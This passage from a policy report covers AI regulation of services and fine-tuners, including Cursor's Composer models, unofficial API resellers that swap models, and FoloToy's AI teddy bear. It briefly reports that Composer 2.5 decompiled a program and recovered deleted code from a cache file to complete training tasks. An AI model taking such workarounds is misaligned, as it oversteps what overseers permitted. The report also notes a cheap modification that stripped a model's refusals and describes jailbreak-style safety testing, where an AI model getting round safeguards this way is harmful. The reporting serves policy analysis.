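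There are fewer registered apps than filed services, which is surprising because an app is much cheaper to build than a model. Many apps may not need to register because they can't influence public opinion. Others, including some that resell foreign models, may be required to register but haven't. The counts show how many companies completed the procedures, but not what share of the market they represent.

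China has also added rules for particular kinds of service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes earlier rules on "deep synthesis", which covers generated text, voices, images and virtual people. Those rules apply to companies that offer a service and to those that supply its technology, so both have duties for the same product. In 2026 China issued separate measures on AI services that interact with people in a human-like way.

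### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Rules based on a service can also have gaps, because legislators have to describe the service in advance. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. As Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains, the Act also applies to a chatbot that is part of such a service. But it doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, doesn't search multiple websites or databases and can't produce pornography. This gap exists because Parliament wrote the Act around social media and search, not because companies restructured their apps to avoid it.

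The gap became a political problem after people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised fake images of women and children. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, could investigate X as a social network, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, it acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers to act against the image tool itself. The Act treats an AI-generated image posted on a social network like any other post, but it might not cover the same image if the person made it in a private chat and never shared it.

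On 16 February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) describes. It planned to do so by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was before Parliament. DW quoted Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promising to "shut a legal loophole". Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an act that was already too prescriptive.

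On 18 March the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). "Develop or supply" could have covered both the lab and the wrapper company. The government opposed this approach and wanted to extend Ofcom's regime instead.

By May 2026, new Acts had given ministers powers to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation. Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to use these powers, but the powers alone don't impose duties on chatbot companies. The government was also consulting on children's online safety until 26 May. The consultation matters for the homework helper because the promised amendment concerned illegal content, and a chatbot can give a child harmful advice without saying anything illegal.

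### The costs of supervising every service

The first drawback of attaching rules to the service is that they cover many more companies than the handful at the frontier. In May 2026 the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) called the number of companion chatbot operators in the state "unknown". It cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, but also mentioned "thousands of knockoffs". General-purpose chatbots that meet the definition would add to the total.

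California has no register of operators, so it will rely on complaints, lawsuits and, for the largest companies, audits. This costs the state less than examining every app, but regulators may not hear of a small operator until a child has been harmed. A register like China's would help regulators find such operators earlier, although a company that ignores the law could also fail to register.

Adam's Law is also vague in places. Operators must assess, among other harms, severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said an almost identical phrase in an earlier draft was nearly impossible to apply, because children differ so much in age and resilience. The objection has some force, since a message that a 17-year-old would laugh at could frighten a nine-year-old. TechNet, a technology trade association,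 complained that the draft's time limits would also apply to ordinary assistants that teenagers use for schoolwork, but the final law kept the limits. If such an assistant counts as a companion, a pupil revising for an exam will have to stop after two hours unless a linked parent account has changed the setting.

The objection that rules on use burden ordinary businesses with paperwork is strongest for small firms. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that annual risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for them. Legislators addressed some of these concerns in the final law, which requires assessments only when a product changes and audits every two years, with the exemption for smaller operators. They also replaced a contested ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers with a ban on flattery that is disproportionate to the context. The new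 wording is plainer but still requires judgement.

The penalties could nevertheless be large for a small company. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If Max had 2,000 users under 18 and its makers negligently failed to set up the crisis protocol, the maximum would be $10 million, ten times the maximum a frontier developer faces for one violation of SB 53. A court could impose much less, but two people running an app would have reason to exclude children. Some children would then lose a useful product, and others might move to an operator that ignores the law.

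There isn't yet enough evidence to tell whether the duties work. TechNet told California's legislators in July 2026 that there was "no empirical record" on SB 243. It was arguing against further regulation, but it was right that the law had been in force for only six months and that the first reports were a year away. Those reports will show how often operators referred users to crisis services, but not how many users needed a referral and didn't get one.

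Prominent cases have relied on older law. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the states accuse OpenAI of breaking laws on unfair and deceptive practices by advertising ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Laws of that kind also apply to wrapper companies, but the states sued one of the largest developers, which also runs its own chatbot, so the suits are little evidence of how willing the states are to pursue small operators.

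On the same day, 40 attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented and celebrity characters. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that these restrictions are incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. A buyer would have less freedom in California from July 2027, when Adam's Law will apply to whoever offers the chatbot to children there, regardless of what the previous owner promised.

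## Cursor's Composer: a fine-tuner near the frontier

Few fine-tuners use enough compute to cross the EU's one-third threshold and become model providers. Anysphere, a San Francisco company, probably did. It makes the coding tool Cursor, through which it sold programmers access to other companies' models long before it had its own. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, which came close to the best models at coding. Anysphere built it by further training an open-weight Chinese model, which its announcement didn't mention.

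### A launch that left out the base model

Cursor had ordinary commercial reasons to want its own model. It was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which limited its freedom to set prices, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). There is no sign that Cursor was trying to avoid a rule.

When Cursor announced Composer 2 on 19 March, it said the model came from further training on "a base model" but didn't name the base. A developer called Fynn identified it within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a small server and found the model's internal identifier in an outgoing request. The identifier pointed to Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released in January.

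Cursor then confirmed the origin. One of its founders, Aman Sanger, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Lee Robinson, who runs developer education at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026)). In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership".

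Later that month, Cursor's research team named Kimi K2.5 as the base model in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) and described the further training. The team first trained the model on a large dataset, mostly code. Then it gave the model coding tasks in a close copy of the Cursor product, scored several attempts at each task and adjusted the weights to favour the better attempts.

On Cursor's own benchmark, which uses tasks from its engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The improvement was much less clear on a public test of fixing software problems in several programming languages. Composer 2 scored 73.7 on that test, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's setup and 73.0 in Moonshot's.

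### The licence required a name

Moonshot released Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, under a modified MIT licence, a common open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell software. The modification, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, applies to commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. These products must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 in their user interface, even if they use a derivative of the model.

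Cursor was probably well above the revenue limit. It earned $608 million between 14 August and the end of September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). It is less clear whether Cursor broke the licence. K2.5 also came with a modified MIT licence, but the partnership with Moonshot may have replaced the public terms, and neither company has published the agreement. In May, the agency Digital Applied (2026) still described the attribution question as publicly unresolved.

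The clause would be hard to apply even without a separate agreement. In *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Duan, 2025), a contributor to an open-source licensing forum asked what counted as a derivative work, and whether a company would owe attribution if it only used Kimi to clean data for its own model. It was also unclear how to count monthly users when a licensee can pass the licence on to others.

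Still, the licence made Composer 2's origin a legal question on the first day, and no regulator had made it one. Even if Composer 2 had been a frontier model, the American frontier laws would not have required Cursor to name the base model, because a basic transparency report doesn't have to include it. The documentation the EU requires is for regulators and companies that build on the model. Neither the American nor the EU rules require an app to display its model's name, as China does for registered apps.

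But a licence is a weak way to inform the public. Only the licensor can normally enforce it, and Moonshot was happy with the arrangement. Cursor's customers learned which model they were using because one programmer investigated.

### How much compute Cursor added

A common estimate of the compute used to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

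Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Digital Applied puts the training data for Kimi K2 at 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a minimum for the base, because Moonshot trained K2 further to produce K2.5. To illustrate, the right-hand column of the table shows the results if we assume the extra training used as much compute as training K2 did.

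| Operations | Base = Kimi K2's training only | Base = twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of the base, the EU line | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's own training for Composer 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2 in total | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 in total | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

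Robinson's figure is enough to test the one-third rule, whatever the size of the base. If the base supplied a quarter of the total, Cursor supplied three quarters, which is three times as much as the base and nine times the one-third line. Even if Robinson were badly wrong, Cursor would exceed the line as long as the base supplied less than three quarters of the total.

Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, and this time Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in the announcement. Cursor says on its product page, *Composer*, that 85% of the model's compute "goes into additional training and RL" (reinforcement learning, the stage with scored attempts). The newsletter handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, reported this as 85% on "post-training and RL", which is too narrow because Cursor also continued the pretraining. If the remaining 15% went into the base model, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as the base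 model did, or 17 times the EU line. The percentage measures only compute, not how much of the model's ability came from Cursor, which started from all of Moonshot's weights.

The totals are less certain than the ratios. "About a quarter" could easily mean 20% or 30%, which would put Composer 2 between 1 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ in the left-hand column. The Decoder reported Robinson's figure as a quarter of the pretraining, not of all compute. In that case, the reinforcement learning would be additional and Cursor's share would be larger. Cursor hasn't explained whether it compared operations, chip hours or money. It is also unclear whether it counted the compute used to generate attempts at the coding tasks. Its technical report describes the training at length but gives no total for tokens or operations.

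### Inside the European rules and outside the American ones

On these figures, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2 under the EU's guidelines, assuming it offers the model there. That would be true even if Moonshot's compute were treated as unknown, because Cursor's own 9 × 10²⁴ operations also exceed the fixed thresholds that would then apply. Cursor might argue that a coding model is too narrow to count as general-purpose, but that argument looks weak because Composer 2 also answers questions and writes plans in ordinary language.

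Systemic risk is harder to settle. The Act presumes it when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5 seems to fall below that line. Composer 2 is probably above it if the base model's compute counts towards the total, but the margin is so small that rounding could change the result. Composer 2.5 is clearer, because Cursor's own share exceeds 10²⁵ in both columns. Cursor would then have the Act's heavier duties for models with systemic risk, while Moonshot would have only the lighter ones for the underlying model.

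That result makes sense here, because Cursor's training produced behaviour that Moonshot could hardly have tested for. Cursor gave Composer 2.5 exercises in which it had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case the model instead found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another it decompiled a program to reconstruct what it needed. Cursor found these workarounds with its monitoring tools and described them publicly. But handyai noted that the launch came without a system card, where developers usually report a model's safety tests.

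The state frontier laws don't apply to either model, because the laws require a total above 10²⁶ operations and the highest estimate in the table is 4 × 10²⁵. Anysphere's revenue therefore made no difference. A model trained with perhaps an eighth of the threshold's compute performed about as well as leading general-purpose models on Cursor's benchmark, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about compute thresholds, at least for coding. Coding ability also matters for cyberattacks, one of the dangers these laws address.

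Cursor has said it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI business, using ten times more total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the new model would use 2 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ operations, which would make whoever trains it a frontier developer.

### SpaceX buys the fine-tuner

SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, obtained the right to buy Cursor in April 2026 and completed the purchase on 14 August, at a valuation of $60 billion. On 30 November it renamed the product Grok Build. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company rewrote the window where programmers manage AI agents but left the editor, existing sessions and support for other companies' models unchanged. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product also kept Cursor's agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools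 and carry out tasks.

The product changed much less than its owner did. Cursor says the new partnership gives it access to Colossus 2, a data centre with the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that capacity, a training run using the whole site could pass 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

Under the state laws, the purchase adds SpaceX's revenue to Anysphere's but doesn't make Composer 2.5 a frontier model, so the laws' duties still don't cover it. A law of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could cover it from the day of the purchase.

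The purchase changed what the company could do next, even though programmers were still using the same model. Cursor had data about how programmers work and experience in training models on it, and SpaceX had the computing power. Entity-based rules are meant for combinations like that, which is why the rules on a coding tool can depend on who owns it.

In the EU, which regulator supervises a coding tool could depend on which model the programmer selects. The EU's AI Office would supervise Grok Build when it runs Composer, because the tool and the model now have the same owner, but a national regulator would probably take over when it runs an Anthropic model.

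### The House report on Chinese models

On 29 April the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the chamber's select committee on China wrote to Anysphere about Composer 2, asking how it had chosen Kimi K2.5, what security tests it had done and whom it had told. According to the committees, Cursor had more than a million daily users and customers in over half of the 500 largest American companies.

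The two committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their findings on 20 November. Their report (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) compares Chinese open-weight models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent billions to replace. The chairmen think the models will be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products.

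They used three companies as examples. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would not have revealed that they used Chinese models. The third example was Cursor's Composer 2 (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)).

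There is good evidence that the use of Chinese models is widespread and hard to see, but weaker evidence that companies depend on them. DoorDash said it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could stop using most of the others almost immediately. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees also accepted that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Still, Cursor had few obvious alternatives. The three open models it named as candidates for Composer 2's base all came from Chinese developers.

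The report's 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models and a standard for recording where models come from. The chairmen also want systematic government testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

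A bill of materials would address what went wrong at Composer 2's launch, and it would work for wrappers as well as fine-tuners. It would cost a small company little if its supplier told it what was in the model. The ban would have to define which models it covers, and the Composer case makes that difficult. By compute, Composer 2.5 is 85% American, and the EU's rule would treat Cursor as its provider. But the chairmen are concerned that a derivative keeps the original model's training and behaviour, which doesn't depend on how much compute someone adds later. A ban based on that concern would have to cover Composer 2.5, and perhaps models that learned from a Chinese model's output.

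### What Moonshot can still control

A developer that rents out its model can cut off a customer's access, a power Moonshot gave up by releasing the weights of Kimi K2.5. OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026. It has since extended that access without announcing a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), but it could still cut Cursor off. Moonshot could end its partnership with Cursor and might persuade Fireworks to stop hosting Kimi K2.5, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere.

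Moonshot can sue a company that breaks the licence, which works best against a large, identifiable business. It can also change the terms for later models, as it did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. The House report notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that doesn't like the new terms can keep using the old model, although that model will fall behind newer ones.

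None of this affects the copies already in circulation, so safety work meant to reach every user has to happen before release, and even then others can undo it. The House report describes an assessment of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. The model refused about 95% of harmful requests at first, but only between 3% and 6% after a modification that cost an estimated $4,400.

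If an H100 costs $2 an hour, that money buys around 3 × 10²¹ useful operations. The EU's one-third threshold for a model the size of Kimi K2 would be about 300 times higher, so removing the refusals would not normally make anyone the model's provider.

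## Unofficial resellers of frontier models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, unlike Moonshot, keep the weights of their leading models private, so a customer has to buy access from them or from a company that forwards requests to them. Some of these companies have no permission to sell access, and their customers may pay for one model and get another.

### Authorised and unofficial resale

Plenty of resale is authorised. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and AWS sells Anthropic's through Bedrock. Routers such as OpenRouter offer many developers' models through one account and disclose which supplier handles the requests. If the maker of the homework helper buys access in one of these ways, it knows which company runs the model and has a contract with an identifiable business.

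An unofficial reseller sells access to a model through its own credentials and doesn't disclose where it sends customers' requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) calls such services "shadow APIs" if they also sell in places where the developer doesn't offer its models. The paper excludes cloud platforms, routers that disclose their suppliers, and software that only forwards a customer's own credentials.

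Developers forbid this kind of resale. OpenAI's business terms bar customers from reselling or redistributing API keys. The company also warns that using or reselling its API in unsupported countries, which include China, Russia and Iran, can lead to suspension. Anthropic also prohibits sales in regions it doesn't support. Some customers turn to resellers because of these regional restrictions, and others because official access is expensive or hard to pay for.

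The trade has continued anyway. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes rapid growth in the resale of Claude. In one ordinary Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sold access to it, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The total size of the trade is unknown. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) puts the number of servers at 80,000 in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary.

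### Seventeen sellers in 187 papers

Zhang and colleagues looked for resellers in the published code of academic papers. They started with two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, where 2,113 accepted papers had code available. Of these, 92 projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched the code-hosting site GitHub for other projects that used the same resellers, checked those projects for further resellers, and repeated the search until they found nothing new.

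The researchers found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. The researchers kept the papers anonymous and did not accuse anyone of misconduct, since no norm had required authors to check which model they were reaching. The method finds resellers that academics use, so it may miss those that mainly serve businesses or the public.

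The researchers could not establish a transparent identity for 15 of the 17 services. To count as transparent, a service needed a legal name, a registration number, and published terms or a privacy policy. Two services had already closed when the researchers took measurements in late 2025, and two more closed before they finished the paper.

### Three resellers against the official APIs

The researchers chose three services, which they call A, E and H, for closer testing. All three were popular and publicly accessible, and offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Service E labelled some of its cheaper options as degraded or distilled, so the researchers bought only options it labelled as official.

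They tested eight models from each service, 24 combinations in all. They sent identical questions to the resellers and the official APIs, matched the settings as far as the services allowed, and averaged three runs.

| | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An individual | An individual | A company |
| Average drop in accuracy, maths and science | 9.81 points | 2.64 points | 6.46 points |
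| Average drop in accuracy, medicine and law | 16.96 points | 15.71 points | 14.75 points |
| Models that failed the identity test | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of the drop in medicine and law. It answered 83.82% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly through Google's own API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. One question concerned a woman in labour with major bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The official model chose the right answer in all three runs, while all three resellers got it wrong every time. The drop was much smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, where the official and reseller answers were either both right or both wrong at least 92% of the time.

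The resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst result in the audit but passed the identity test, so it may have been the real model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. That may be only part of the explanation, because DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length, scored 73% on the same questions through its official API. Cut-off answers or altered prompts could also have lowered Gemini's score.

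Models accessed through resellers gave more harmful answers than the official versions in some safety tests and less harmful answers in others. The researchers sent harmful requests disguised with four known attacks, and another model rated the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Under one attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through OpenAI, both close to zero. Under another, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. The resellers' version may have scored lower because its answers were less useful, rather than because it was better at refusing. A model that gives worse answers to medical questions may also give less useful answers to dangerous ones.

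### What the identity test can prove

The identity test, called LLMmap, sends a model a fixed set of questions and converts the answers into a list of numbers, *x*. It then measures the distance to a stored list, *m*, for each of 60 known models:

distance = √( Σ (*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)² )

The researchers matched each of the 24 combinations to the closest stored model. Eleven (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model, but at more than 1.25 times the official API's distance. For example, GPT-5-mini's distance from its stored list was 14.57 through OpenAI and 18.63 through service A.

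Some of the mismatches look like a cheap model sold under an expensive name. Service H's "GPT-4o-mini" matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and Service A charged OpenAI's full price for a "GPT-5" that matched Zhipu's GLM-4-9B. Both matches are small open-weight models. But in four of the 11 failures, the match was a newer or larger model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller would gain little from such a swap, so careless routing or an error in the test seems more likely.

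The researchers checked the test on six services of their own, three honest and three with a substituted model. The test wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11. But the check was easier than the real task, because the researchers knew that the substitutes were among the 60 stored models. If a reseller uses a model that isn't on the list, LLMmap can only return the closest match. That may have happened with the "GPT-5" from services A and E, which scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, where a model as small as GLM-4-9B would probably have done far worse.

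Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and say that it doesn't establish what the seller intended. A reseller could itself have bought from a dishonest supplier. The researchers also limit their findings on behaviour to the three services they tested between September and December 2025, excluding the other 14.

Price did not indicate quality in this sample. Service A charged seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers compare the reseller market to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. An honest reseller has to pay for the real model but can't easily prove that it does, so a dishonest one can undercut it.

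### The developer's tests and the customer's model

Laws on developers protect a wrapper's users only if the wrapper runs the model that the developer tested. Suppose the maker of the homework helper reads OpenAI's transparency report, chooses GPT-5 and unknowingly buys access from a seller that delivers a different model. The report, though accurate, describes a model that the pupils never use. The replacement may have been trained with too little compute for the frontier laws to cover it. Even if the model is genuine, the seller may have changed its settings, as may have happened with Gemini.

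The app company would also pass on the mistake in good faith. An American bill of materials, or the model name that China requires registered apps to display, would contain whatever the reseller had told the company. The banks that worked with Synapse had a similar problem when they relied on its faulty ledger. If the app then harmed a child, investigators might test the wrong model, and the reseller might have closed before they discovered the error.

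A safety paper that reports how often "GPT-5" follows harmful instructions may describe a different model, and a regulator that relies on the paper could overestimate or underestimate the danger of the real GPT-5.

The American frontier AI laws don't cover the reseller itself, and the EU's AI Act probably gives it no duties if it sells only API access. Zhang and colleagues think such resellers break Chinese rules on AI services, but those rules are hard to enforce against anonymous sellers.

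### Which rules could reach the seller

**Consumer deception law** fits the offence best, because selling one model under another's name is a false claim about a product. Finding the seller and proving that the claim is false are difficult. A regulator with legal powers could demand invoices and server records, which would be much better evidence than a fingerprint. But most of the sellers in the audit were anonymous individuals paid through Chinese services, so an American or European consumer agency would need help from China. Service H would be an easier target because it is a registered company.

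A developer can close a reseller's account under their contract, but it has no agreement with the reseller's customers and may not know who they are. Contracts are least useful against the worst resellers. If a reseller advertises GPT-5 but runs a small open-weight model on its own server, OpenAI has no account to close, although it might sue over the use of its name.

**Payment controls** look like a more promising way to identify sellers. Sixteen of the 17 services accepted Alipay or WeChat, and payment companies normally know who holds an account. Only three accepted USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, so controls on cryptocurrency alone would have missed most of the sellers in the audit. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) emphasises cryptocurrency, but its publisher, Chainalysis, sells tools for tracing it. Hosting companies could also shut down resellers'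 servers, but thousands are in use, so they would have to keep doing it.

**Identity checks** by the developer can stop some resellers from opening accounts. Anthropic has been tightening its checks, yet resellers in China were still offering Claude at about 10% of the official price in August 2026, according to Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026), which summarises research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. A check confirms who opened an account but doesn't identify who later sends requests through it. Stricter checks also take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and a two-person app company may find them harder to pass than a large one.

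American law already uses such checks for chips. Since January 2026, exporters of certain AI chips to China can qualify for case-by-case licence review by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if they meet several conditions. These include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The state frontier laws don't list a similar check on API customers among developers' duties.

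Zhang and colleagues propose that developers offer a simple service for confirming that an API connects to the model it names. They also suggest cheaper access for academics, which would reduce demand for resellers. Some independent sites already test for substitution, and some sellers display "model verification passed" badges. A badge is weak evidence because a seller can pass the test and change the model the next day, so Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the checks throughout a study.

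### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The United States has also tightened its rules on remote access to AI chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

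According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. A Malaysian data centre that rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI lab would be well over that threshold. A reseller that passes on a few thousand customers' questions to Claude does not rent out or export any chips.

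The rule therefore doesn't seem to cover the resale of model access. A lawyer might argue that supplying a model's answers amounts to providing computing power "to or for" a Chinese company, but the licence requirement would still concern the chips in the data centre, which the reseller usually isn't involved with. The rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the government had announced in January 2025 but never enforced.

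The Bureau has traditionally held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American server, as long as they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the November rule narrows this position without entirely overturning it.

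The Commerce Department had taken a much broader view in June 2026. In a letter about certain advanced models, it treated API access as a controlled "release". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) contrasts this with the Bureau's earlier opinions. Under that view, selling a Chinese customer access to one of those models could itself require a licence. It is unclear how the letter fits with the November rule. Even the broader view would not cover a seller who advertises an American model but delivers a Chinese open-weight one, because no American model would have been released.

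## A talking toy on GPT-4o: who answers for harm

The Singapore toymaker FoloToy seems to have bought access directly from OpenAI rather than through a reseller, so OpenAI knew whose account to suspend when the company's teddy bear talked to testers about sex and knives in 2025. But OpenAI acted only after a consumer group published the conversations, and a suspension would not have compensated a child who had already been hurt.

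### What the bear told its testers

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer charity, bought four AI toys and managed to test three fully. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst performer as Kumma, a $99 stuffed bear with a microphone and speaker zipped inside. Its maker, FoloToy, gave no age range for it. Kumma was a wrapper that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, although its owner could choose another model on a website.

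On the default model, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When it was running a model from the French developer Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. The sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o. After a researcher mentioned the word "kink", the bear described several kinds and asked which would be most fun to explore. In conversations of up to an hour, it raised new sexual subjects on its own.

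Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and the toys' answers varied from one attempt to the next. The tests are good evidence of what the bear could say, but not of how often it said such things to children.

The other two toys did better. Curio's toy rocket kept refusing to discuss certain subjects even in long conversations. A small robot called Miko 3 usually didn't retain context from one question to the next, so its conversations had little chance to escalate. At least three of the four toys seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's models, so the toymakers' own choices probably explain some of the difference. But the comparison is weaker than the one in MinorBench because the companies didn't all say which model they used.

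Both companies behind Kumma could have acted to make its long conversations safer. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. FoloToy could have ended conversations after a few minutes or checked each reply before the bear spoke it.

### The suspension and the return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for "violating our policies," as it said in a statement carried by OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys and promised a safety audit. It resumed sales before the end of November, after what it called a full week of review and testing.

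Accounts differ on which model the bear used after that. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the choices on FoloToy's website included two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. AFP reported that, according to the website, Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both could be true, since the bear had always offered a choice of models.

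In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have been lying or may have opened a new account under another name. It could also have bought access from a reseller. Parents had no way to find out which was true, and OpenAI didn't explain the discrepancy.

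The bear seems to have improved. When PIRG retested Kumma for its 2026 report, the toy cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A different model, better filters or both could explain the change.

| Date | Step | Who acted | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Published the first tests | PIRG, a charity | Publicity |
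| November 2025 | Suspended FoloToy | OpenAI, the upstream developer | Its contract |
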